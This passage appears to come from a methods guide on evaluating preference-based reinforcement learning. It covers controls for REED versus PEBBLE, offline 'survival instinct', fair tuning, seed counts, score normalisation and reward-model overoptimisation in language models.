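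Button press gives the opposite result. With 2,500 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the new network alone 0.58 and full REED 0.49. The gap between the last two could be due to chance, but the network alone beat full REED in 22 of the 24 combinations of budget and teacher on this task. On sweep into, the two were about even.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED's gains must come from the prediction task, because the new network generally does as well as PEBBLE's or slightly worse. This holds on the two locomotion tasks, but on the two manipulation tasks the network accounts for the whole average gain and the prediction task adds nothing visible. This fits the paper's acknowledgment that the prediction task works less well when observations are very similar, as they are in Meta-World.

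If REED is more robust than PEBBLE to wrong labels on button press, the new network is probably the reason. With 10,000 labels, replacing the oracle with the mistake teacher lowered PEBBLE's score by 0.19 and REED's by 0.04. The control, PEBBLE with the new network, also dropped by 0.04, from 0.70 to 0.66.

In this table, the two versions of REED have identical means and standard deviations for all six teachers on walker-walk with 1,000 labels and on quadruped-walk with 250, so one set of results was probably copied from the other. Leaving out these two budgets doesn't change the pattern.

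### The auxiliary task and the extra data

Besides learning from preferences, REED trains the network on an auxiliary task that uses every step in the replay buffer. Fifty comparisons cover at most 5,000 steps, whereas the buffer on walker-walk holds about 200,000 by the last labelling session. Any task that uses all this experience might improve the reward model, whether or not it involves dynamics.

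Metcalf and colleagues tested this with pixel observations. They replaced next-state prediction with image augmentation, in which the network learns to give an image and a slightly altered copy, such as a cropped one, similar encodings. This task uses the same type of network and the stored images, but it contains no information about what happens next. Its loss is the one used in Distillation REED, so that is the version to compare it with:

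| Task | Auxiliary task | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | Image augmentation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Walker-walk | Next-state prediction | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped-walk | Image augmentation | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped-walk | Next-state prediction | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Cheetah-run | Image augmentation | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
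| Cheetah-run | Next-state prediction | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Walker-walk provides the best evidence that dynamics matter. With 50 labels, PEBBLE scores 0.06 with or without image augmentation, while next-state prediction triples that score. Averaged over the five label budgets, augmentation improves on PEBBLE by about a third as much as Distillation REED does.

On quadruped-walk, it achieves about 60% of the gain, and with 500 labels the two tasks are practically level. On cheetah-run, it achieves about 85%, although the whole gain there is only 0.08. On cheetah-run with 250 labels, image augmentation scores 0.14 and Distillation REED 0.07, a gap of about four times its standard error, while Contrastive REED only ties with augmentation. These results contradict the paper's claim that REED scores higher than image augmentation regardless of the number of labels.

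Learning about dynamics therefore seems to help, but a good part of the benefit with pixels comes from having an auxiliary task at all. Nobody ran this control with state vectors, wrong labels or the manipulation tasks. Image augmentation ignores actions, so REED's remaining advantage could come from learning about actions rather than predicting what they lead to. The reward model in the augmentation runs also had a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with PEBBLE's usual 0.0003.

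A closer control would keep REED's network, loss and data but train the network to recover the current state from its combined encoding of state and action. This task would involve actions but nothing about the future, and it would also work with state vectors. Running REED's prediction task on only the labelled segments would separate the benefit of the task from that of the extra data.

### Exploration, pair selection and computing time

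Exploration is the easiest of these to control, because every method can have the same exploration phase before the first labels. B-Pref (Lee et al.) also gave this phase to the SAC and PPO agents that trained on the true reward. If only the preference-based methods had this phase, their normalised returns would be too high.

Two methods with the same selection rule can still select different pairs. REED trains on its prediction task just before each labelling session, which changes its predictions and therefore the pairs on which its reward models disagree. Some of its gain could come from having the teacher label more useful pairs.

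Metcalf and colleagues froze the finished reward models and used each one to train a new policy from scratch. REED's frozen models still led to better policies than PEBBLE's, so REED's advantage doesn't depend on the policy and the reward model learning together. On quadruped-walk with more than 200 labels, policies learned faster from REED's frozen reward than from the true reward. But each frozen model had learned from its own run's comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage comes from a better way of learning or from better data.

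Swapping data between PEBBLE and REED would separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the comparisons each method collects. A researcher would save the comparisons from one run of each method, train both types of reward model on each set, and use the four frozen models to train new policies. If REED's reward model produces better policies with both sets, it learns more from the same labels. If both types of model produce better policies when trained on REED's comparisons, REED also collects more useful comparisons.

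When a new method has its own selection rule, the study should include a version that selects pairs at random. It should also train the policy with more than one algorithm. In a maze task, Shin and colleagues compared two ways of measuring disagreement. One used several separate networks, and the other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce varied predictions. With one policy algorithm, the policy scored 86.4 with separate networks, 71.6 with random selection and 52.6 with dropout, where 100 is the score with the true reward. With another policy algorithm, CQL, dropout did better than separate networks.

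Computing time is harder to equalise. The REED paper lists extra computing as a limitation, and its settings suggest a large difference. On walker-walk, the prediction task makes 20 passes per update with a batch size of 12. If each pass covers the whole buffer, the last update takes 20 × 200,000 / 12, or about 330,000 gradient steps, for each of the three reward models.

If labels cost more than computing, the extra computing time may be worthwhile, and a study of label efficiency only has to report the hours. The extra time becomes a problem when the study also explains why the method works. PEBBLE should then get the same extra time, either to train its reward models for more steps or to use more than three of them, whichever helps most.

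### Tuning both methods equally

Metcalf and colleagues chose settings for REED's prediction task separately for each task, but kept the original papers' values for PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net. Using published values prevents a researcher from deliberately weakening a baseline, but those values may not suit new conditions. For example, B-Pref's smallest budget was 500 labels, while the REED study goes down to 50.

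Lee and colleagues instead tuned every setting of every algorithm separately for each environment. This is fairer, as long as each method gets a similar number of tuning attempts.

Settings can also favour the condition researchers tuned them for. Shin and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 20 comparisons per labelling round on a running task, and selection by disagreement scored 31.1, 41.6 and 32.5. They suggest that 20 did no better than 10 because they had tuned other settings, such as the number of training iterations, for 10.

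Tuning one method more than another raises its score both by finding better settings and by giving it more chances to get a lucky result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings with three seeds each. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of about 0.12, and the best of the 20 will on average look about 0.22 better than it really is. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this false gain.

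New seeds don't help with the other problem. If the settings really differ, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 is about 0.19 better than a typical one. That improvement is real, but the baseline might have improved just as much if someone had tried 20 settings for it. A fair comparison therefore needs both equal tuning and separate seeds:

1. List the settings that each method may change and the range for each. Include the ones that the methods share, such as the reward model's learning rate.
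2. Give every method the same number of tuning runs. A new method with more settings doesn't get more runs. Include the published values among the baseline's attempts.
3. Use the same rule for all methods about whether settings may differ between tasks, budgets and teachers.
4. Tune with one group of seeds, such as 1 to 3, then fix the settings and run the main experiment with others, such as 11 to 20.
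5. Report each method's score with its default settings as well as its tuned ones. If tuning moves the baseline by more than the gap between the methods, the ranking depends on tuning.
6. Count the labels. Twenty settings with three seeds and 500 labels each take 30,000 labels, which is 60 times the budget of a single run.

Even with equal tuning, choosing settings by the true return uses information that is supposed to be hidden and that someone training a real robot would not have. Tuning on some tasks and testing on others avoids this problem. So does choosing settings by how well the reward model predicts held-out labels, if those labels count towards the budget.

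### When the reward makes no difference

As Shin and colleagues found, a policy trained on a fixed dataset can do well whatever the reward. They used 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning (training without new interaction), and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. These are some of the results, along with the scores from rewards learned with five ways of selecting comparisons. In the last two columns, 100 is the return with the true reward and 0 is the return of a random policy:

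| Dataset | Return, true reward | Return, constant reward | Constant reward, normalised | Learned rewards, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 104 | 89 to 94 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 97 | 94 to 103 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 13 | 61 to 94 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | −16 | 44 to 86 |

On the hopper dataset, a constant reward scores 104, so scores of about 90 with learned rewards don't show that the reward-learning method succeeded. On the half-cheetah dataset, only about 3 points separate a reward with no information from a perfect one, so the dataset can't show which method is better. The mazes can show this because a constant reward fails there.

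To choose datasets, Shin and colleagues compared the result with the true reward to three baselines, which were the zero reward, the constant reward and a random policy. They divided the gap between the true reward's result and the best baseline by the gap between the true reward's result and the worst baseline. Using a threshold of 20% for this ratio, they kept only five of the 17 datasets for their main tests.

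#### How a useless reward can train a good policy

The algorithm in these experiments was advantage-weighted regression. It trains the policy to copy the actions in the dataset, with each action weighted by

weight = exp((R − V) / k)

Here R is the return that followed the action, V is the predicted return from that state and k is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero, so every weight is 1 and the policy imitates the data. This works well if the data come from an expert.

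A constant reward can do better than imitation when episodes vary in length. In the hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls. If every step has a reward of 1, a 1,000-step episode has a return of 1,000, and one that ends in a fall after 200 steps has a return of 200. The algorithm gives more weight to the actions in the longer episode, so it learns to avoid falling even though the reward contains no information about the task.

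In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied the effect on a much larger scale. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. Besides zero rewards, they tried random rewards and the negative of the true reward. On several hopper and walker datasets, two of the algorithms still produced good policies from these wrong rewards, and a few of those policies beat the ones trained on the true reward.

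The paper's explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they treat outcomes the data don't show as bad. The policy therefore tends to stay in situations the data cover, which the paper calls a survival instinct. This leads to good behaviour only if the data are biased towards good behaviour, for example because recording stopped whenever the robot fell.

The effect was much weaker when the data included many ways to survive. On the hopper and walker datasets that mix behaviour from many policies, wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information, and wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

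The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the algorithm. On the walker datasets, CQL almost completely failed with wrong rewards, while the decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward. A control result therefore applies only to the algorithm used to obtain it.

Li, Misra and colleagues also propose a score for how much a dataset favours good behaviour:

bias = J / (J − W)

The bias depends on J, the best achievable return, and W, the lowest of the returns from zero, random and negated rewards. If J is 100, the bias is 1 when W is 0 and 5 when W is 80. It is infinite when W reaches J, as it was on the expert datasets for hopper and walker with one of the algorithms tested.

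They learned of Shin and colleagues' results only after submitting their paper. In their reply, they agree that offline algorithms act like imitation learning on expert data, but say that this doesn't explain the good results on data from weaker policies. Survival and biased data can explain those results too.

#### Controls for a fixed dataset

A study on a fixed dataset should also train policies on zero, constant and random rewards, using the same algorithm and number of seeds as the main runs. Zero rewards show how well the algorithm performs from the data alone. A positive constant reward shows how much episode length reveals about the task. Random rewards between 0 and 1 also favour long episodes, but they show whether the algorithm still works when rewards vary arbitrarily.

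Training a reward model on comparisons with random labels is also worthwhile. This keeps the network, its output range and any rescaling of the rewards, all of which can affect the policy even when the labels contain no information.

The reward model's output range can affect performance. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks fell severely unless the reward model's final layer prevented negative rewards. According to the paper, the survival instinct may be involved. It uses this layer only for the hopper and walker, whose episodes can end early.

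Comparisons of equally long segments can't determine the reward's constant offset, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. Suppose two reward models fit the labels equally well, but one gives 0.5 per step and the other gives −0.5. If falling ends the episode, the first model gives 500 for surviving 1,000 steps and 100 for falling after 200. The second gives −500 for surviving and −100 for falling, so the policy may learn to fall. Two methods whose networks have different output ranges could perform differently for this reason alone.

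### Re-running published baselines

A reported gain can disappear when other researchers run the baseline themselves. Kim and colleagues reported that their Preference Transformer outperformed a plain network, but the plain network did better in the *Uni-RLHF* experiments with human labels. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that a plain network produced better rewards.

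That paper examined the rewards to find out why. In the hopper task, the plain network's rewards followed the robot's jumps, landings and falls. The transformer's rewards responded little to these events and rose and fell in a 200-step cycle during the first 600 steps. The paper also warns that a transformer can't reliably label a whole episode at once, because the episode includes sequence positions that weren't used in training. Whether the transformer beats the plain network could therefore depend on how a study applies it to long episodes.

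A transformer can use earlier steps in a segment, which a plain network can't, so in the original comparison Kim and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older type of network with memory, as a control. If memory alone explained the gain, the LSTM should have matched the transformer. But the transformer also learned how much weight to give each step's reward, while the LSTM weighted all steps equally.

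The REED study re-ran three of PEBBLE's successors. These are the average normalised returns over its tasks and budgets with four teachers (oracle, mistake, noisy and equal):

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.53 |
| SURF | 0.54 |
| RUNE | 0.46 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.50 |
| Contrastive REED | 0.68 |

The original papers on SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net all present their methods as improvements on PEBBLE, but none of the three beats it by more than 0.01 here. Their gains may depend on the original tasks and budgets, or on settings that Metcalf and colleagues didn't retune, so these averages are weak evidence that the methods don't work. The same caution applies to REED's lead, because REED was the only method in the table with settings chosen for these experiments.

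To tell whether a baseline is weak or was re-run badly, researchers should first reproduce its published score under the original conditions, using the original code where possible. If the scores match, they can change the task, budget or teacher and attribute any drop to that change. If they don't match, the study should report both scores and check whether the new method still beats the higher one.

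## Scoring, repeating and averaging the runs

Each run produces a learning curve, which tracks the policy's true return over training. Researchers have to turn hundreds of these curves into a few scores, and how they do it can change which method looks better.

### Two kinds of normalised return

Two different formulas go by the name "normalised return". Lee and colleagues use the return of the finished policy:

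final score = (return of the policy trained on the learned reward) / (return of the policy trained on the true reward)

Metcalf and colleagues calculate this ratio throughout training and average it:

training score = (1/T) × sum over t of (learned-reward policy's return at t) / (true-reward policy's return at t)

Here T is the number of points in training at which they compare the two policies. In this invented example, the formulas rank two methods in opposite orders:

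| Trained on | Return 1 | Return 2 | Return 3 | Return 4 | Return 5 | Final score | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200 | 500 | 800 | 900 | 900 | | |
| Method A | 160 | 400 | 600 | 630 | 630 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 20 | 100 | 400 | 720 | 855 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Method B ends up with the better policy but takes longer to learn it. The final score suits someone who only needs the finished policy, while the training score is also higher for methods that learn quickly. Both scores come from the same curves, so a study can report both without extra runs.

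The training score is less reliable early in training, when both returns are small. If the true-reward policy had earned 20 instead of 200 at the first checkpoint, method A's ratio there would be 8 and its training score would rise to 2.19. Dividing the sum of A's returns by the sum of the true-reward policy's returns gives a more sensible 0.78.

The final score depends on which checkpoints count as final. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) averages each run's last several checkpoints. Using only the last checkpoint makes the scores of its less stable baselines vary more across seeds. Taking each run's best checkpoint is worse because it favors checkpoints that scored high by chance. If ten checkpoints fluctuate around the same level with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best will be about 0.15 too high on average.

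### Scores above 1, and scores with different denominators

A score can exceed 1 because the denominator is the return that one algorithm achieved with the true reward in a limited time, not the best achievable return, and a learned reward can be easier to learn from. With the training score, a policy that only learns faster can also score above 1.

The highest score in the REED paper is 1.6, for PrefPPO with Contrastive REED on quadruped-walk with 2,000 labels from the noisy teacher. The same combination scored 1.5 with 500 labels but 0.56 with 1,000. That drop is more than five times its standard error, and there is no obvious reason for doubling the labels to cause it. The 1.6 is therefore weak evidence that training on noisy labels can beat training on the true reward.

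High scores can also hide failures in an average. Scores of 1.6 and 0.4 average 1.0, although the second policy is poor. The optimality gap, one of the measures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), avoids this by averaging how far scores fall below a target, such as 1, and counting any score above the target as a shortfall of 0. With a target of 1, the gap for these two scores is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3.

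Scores with different denominators aren't comparable. Suppose SAC, which PEBBLE uses, earns 900 when trained on the true reward, and PPO, which PrefPPO uses, earns 500. A PEBBLE policy that earns 720 scores 0.80 relative to SAC, while a PrefPPO policy that earns 475 scores 0.95 relative to PPO, even though the PEBBLE policy is much better.

On walker-walk with 1,000 oracle labels, the REED paper gives PrefPPO a score of 1.0 and PEBBLE 0.85. It divides PEBBLE's returns by SAC's but doesn't state the denominator for PrefPPO. If the denominator was PPO's return, the scores show how much each method lost by not having the true reward, but they don't show which method trained the better walker. Comparing the two methods requires raw returns or a shared denominator.

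### Testing the reward instead of the policy

A good policy doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. In the online loop, the reward model changes as the policy improves, so no policy learns from scratch with the final version. This matters for reusing the reward with a better algorithm or a different network.

The easiest test to run is accuracy on held-out comparisons, pairs that the reward model didn't train on. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of error. One is the number of pairs for which the model ranks the wrong segment higher. The other is the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. A model that gives the right segment a 51% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance are equally accurate, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

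Studies need to state how they score ties, where the model predicts exactly 50%. Bewley and colleagues' first measure counts ties as errors, so a constant reward would get every pair wrong instead of half of them. The test labels should come from an oracle where possible, because a perfect model would score only 80% if 20% of the labels were wrong. All methods also need to be scored on the same test pairs, with segments from every method and every stage of training.

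Distance measures compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without comparisons or a policy. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which works in three steps:

1. Choose a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Adjust both reward functions to remove differences that can't change the best policy. An example is a bonus for moving towards a place that the agent loses again when it moves away.
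3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over these transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.32. But the result depends on which transitions are chosen. If the learned reward is far too high in one rare state, the correlation may hardly change, but a policy trained on that reward may still learn to go there.

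#### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

The most direct test of a learned reward is to freeze it, train a new policy from scratch and measure that policy's true return. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) did this on HalfCheetah, a running task. They varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, up to 8 million time steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

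Longer training improved the original policies but made the fresh ones worse. In an example dataset from the longest setting, most segments had high returns, while a dataset from a 1-million-step run covered poor and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had too few examples of the transition from poor to good behaviour to guide an untrained policy. They didn't find the same effect in their small grid-like environments, so it may depend on the task.

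In one of those environments, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the rewards from five networks were averaged, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so scoring only those would not have shown the benefit of using five networks.

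REED's frozen rewards worked fairly well for training new policies. On walker-walk, the new policies were usually slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward, which Metcalf and colleagues interpret as overfitting. On quadruped-walk with more than 200 labels, the new policies were better than the originals, perhaps because they did not learn from an early, inaccurate version of the reward.

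Metcalf and colleagues also found that, with few labels, REED's predicted rewards changed less between updates than PEBBLE's. This may help the policy, but stability doesn't measure reward quality, since a constant reward would be perfectly stable.

The length of retraining matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trained new policies on them. These policies were near-optimal in all three environments tested. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during reward learning. The paper recommends training both for the same number of steps. Anyone who plans to train for longer should also test the longer run.

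Retraining runs that share a learned reward are not independent. Suppose ten rewards with five fresh policies each give 50 scores, and the standard deviation is 0.15 between rewards and also 0.15 between policies trained on the same reward. The standard error of the average is then √(0.15² / 10 + 0.15² / 50), or 0.052. Treating the scores as 50 independent runs would give 0.030. Adding rewards reduces the error faster than adding policies per reward. If an uninformative reward can produce good behaviour, the test also needs a constant-reward control.

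### The interquartile mean

A few failed runs can pull an average down a long way. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Here are ten invented scores in order:

0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.99

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of ten scores is 2.5, which software often rounds down, removing two scores from each end. The IQM is then (0.62 + 0.70 + 0.74 + 0.78 + 0.80 + 0.84) / 6 = 0.75. Removing exactly 2.5 scores from each end, by giving 0.62 and 0.84 half weight, also gives 0.75. The mean of all ten scores is 0.65 and the median is 0.76. The IQM is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median, which here depends on only two runs.

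However, if eight of ten runs solve a manipulation task every time and two never solve it, the IQM is still a perfect 1.0. When a study pools scores across tasks, the IQM can also leave out a whole task, because the hardest of four may supply the entire bottom quarter. It's therefore worth reporting the share of failed runs and the scores for each task.

A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a pooled IQM:

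1. For each task, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats.
2. Pool the drawn scores and calculate the IQM.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing runs within each task keeps the mix of tasks the same in every sample. Otherwise, some samples would contain more easy tasks than others, and the interval would also reflect that difference. Lee and colleagues report interquartile means (IQMs) with 95% intervals from ten runs.

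Advice differs on how many runs the bootstrap needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* finds that bootstrap intervals work well from about ten runs per task. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise against a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, because with five runs the test found false differences about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They compared averages on a single task, whereas pooling several tasks provides more scores.

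For one task with ten seeds, Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues prefer, is safer. It compares two averages without assuming that both methods' scores vary by the same amount. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrap intervals by default, but a t-based interval when the distribution of scores allows it.

### How many seeds a study needs

Two groups of runs of the same algorithm can differ significantly even when only the random seeds change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five and found a significant difference between them (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same program and got p = 0.031.

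The number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference d is approximately

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). If both standard deviations are 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.01, or about 63 seeds per method. With the same standard deviations, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.25 with ten seeds per method and about 0.35 with five, the number in Li and colleagues' noise study.

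The table is based on the REED paper's walker-walk results, which all use ten seeds. For each method, it gives the number of seeds needed to detect a true difference from PEBBLE as large as the published one.

| Method | Lead over PEBBLE, 50 labels | Seeds needed | Lead over PEBBLE, 500 labels | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive REED | 0.41 | Fewer than 10 | 0.16 | 19 |
| Distillation REED | 0.45 | Fewer than 10 | 0.12 | 40 |
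| SURF | 0.26 | Fewer than 10 | 0.04 | 230 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.17 | Fewer than 10 | 0.03 | 630 |
| RUNE | 0.02 | 480 | 0.02 | 1,400 |

Ten seeds were enough to detect a difference in most of the comparisons at 50 labels but in none at 500. Even Contrastive REED's lead of 0.16 is only 2.04 times its standard error, just short of the 2.10 that Welch's test requires. If the true lead is 0.16, an experiment of this size would miss it about half the time. The small leads of SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE at 500 labels are almost no evidence of which method is best, but few people would think it worth running 1,400 seeds to confirm an improvement of 0.02.

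For a new study, the difference used in the formula should be the smallest one worth detecting, chosen in advance. A difference observed in a few runs may be too large by chance, and the formula would then give too few seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating the spread from a pilot with about ten seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 for the pilot, because small samples tend to underestimate the spread. They also recommend then using more seeds than the formula gives.

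*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows that very small samples can mislead. With three seeds, the order of the methods was unclear for most of training. On two of the eight tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. *CRAX* reports that using more than five seeds brings little improvement on most tasks, but its intervals on the hardest tasks were still around 30% with ten seeds.

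The number of seeds needed also depends on the type of score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in a grid world. Detecting a 10-point difference in the percentage of seeds that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369. Comparing average success takes far fewer, because it uses how well each run did, not just whether it learned the task. Some claims about new situations needed more test maps instead, since extra seeds can't make up for a small set of maps.

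Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number needed. The researcher subtracts the two scores for each seed and uses the standard deviation of these differences:

pairs needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences)² / d²

If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 across shared seeds, their differences also have a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting a gap of 0.1 then takes 32 pairs instead of 63. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that most benchmark studies still use independent seeds. The correlation, which a pilot can measure, may be low in online preference learning because two runs with the same seed soon collect different data. It should be higher on a fixed dataset, where both methods can share the same random subset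 of comparisons.

### Averages over tasks and budgets

An average over conditions gives more weight to tasks with more conditions. In the REED paper's main results, six of the ten conditions are locomotion and four are manipulation. Across all ten, Meta-Reward-Net averages 0.57 and SURF 0.55. If locomotion and manipulation count equally, Meta-Reward-Net's lead shrinks from 0.025 to 0.005. Averaging over budgets within each task and then over tasks gives each task equal weight, however many budgets it has.

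A single wrong entry can matter more than the weights. If the main results did swap the scores of Contrastive REED and Meta-Reward-Net on quadruped-walk with 50 labels, correcting the swap lowers Meta-Reward-Net's average to 0.52, below SURF's, and raises Contrastive REED's from 0.64 to 0.69.

#### Collapsed and missing runs

Counting Distillation REED's four collapsed conditions as zero gives roughly its published average of 0.47, and leaving them out gives 0.80. Zero is probably too low, because even a policy that has learned nothing earns some reward. But leaving them out would mean comparing only Distillation REED's easier conditions with all of PEBBLE's conditions.

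The same problem arises with individual seeds. Suppose six of a method's ten runs score 0.80 and four collapse to 0.05. The average is 0.50, but it rises to 0.80 if the researcher drops the collapsed runs. The method then beats a baseline that scores 0.60 every time only if those runs are dropped.

A collapsed run still produces a policy, so the fairest approach is to include its return in the average and report the number of collapses separately. If a run fails because of a computer crash unrelated to the method, the researcher can repeat it with the same seed. If a score cannot be recovered, the researcher can calculate the average twice, with the lowest and highest plausible values, to see whether the missing score could change the ranking.

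#### Many comparisons at once

The REED paper's main results allow 46 comparisons between PEBBLE and another method, excluding the collapsed conditions. If every method were equally good, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences. The chance of at least one would be about 91% if the tests were independent, but they aren't quite independent because they share PEBBLE's runs.

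The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends two ways to correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.1% for 46 tests. This makes false differences rare, but detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes about 135 seeds per method instead of 63. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false results among the differences a study reports.

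The solution that takes less compute is to choose one main comparison before the runs start, such as Contrastive REED against PEBBLE averaged over all tasks, and test only that at the 5% level. Researchers can still use the other comparisons to decide what to test next, with new seeds.

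## Reward models for language models

Developers also use comparisons to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A labeller picks the better of two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns from many such choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The Bradley-Terry formula still links labels to rewards, but the reward model usually gives a whole response one score instead of a reward for every step. The parts of a comparison study correspond like this:

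| Control studies | Language studies |
|---|---|
| Task | Prompt |
| Segment | Response |
| Simulated teacher with the ground-truth reward | A larger "gold" reward model |
| State vector or image | Text, or a frozen embedding of it |
| True return of the policy | Gold score of the responses |

Most studies use a fixed dataset, sampling and labelling the responses once before training. Researchers train one reward model for all the prompts and test it on prompts outside the training data. The number of prompts therefore matters as well as the number of comparisons, since 300 comparisons could cover 300 prompts once each or one prompt 300 times.

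The reward model is often a pretrained language model that reads the full text, with a new final layer that outputs a number. An option that takes less compute is to save an embedding of each response from a pretrained language model and train a small network on those. As with images, the embeddings may leave out details that matter for the reward.

### A larger model as the labeller

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the set-up with a gold reward model. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and acted as an oracle, scoring both responses in a pair and always labelling the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, used each proxy to improve a policy, and scored the results with the gold model.

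Like a simulated teacher, the gold model provides cheap labels and an exact score, but it imitates human judgement imperfectly. If it overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to do the same will score well. Gao and colleagues list this gap between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their study.

The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As N grows, the gold score of the chosen response first rises and then often falls, because the proxy increasingly selects responses that it overrates. This is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows

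gain = d × (u − v × d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The constants u and v depend on the proxy. Suppose proxy A has u = 1 and v = 0.2, and proxy B has u = 0.8 and v = 0.1. A leads by 0.10 at N = 6, the two tie at about N = 150, and B leads by 0.25 at N = 10,000. A ranking measured at only one value of N can therefore be wrong at another.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To check whether the small datasets simply gave too few gradient steps, they made four passes over the same data instead of one. The gold score didn't change, whereas one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. The REED budget experiments lacked this kind of control.

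### Wrong labels and groups of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added label errors to this set-up. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained proxies on 46,000 prompts, with either no wrong labels or 25%. They then compared single proxies with ensembles of five, trained on the same data from different seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. Here are invented scores for two responses, with the penalty set to half the variance:

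| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Y | 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The mean selects Y because one proxy badly overrates it, while the other two rules select X.

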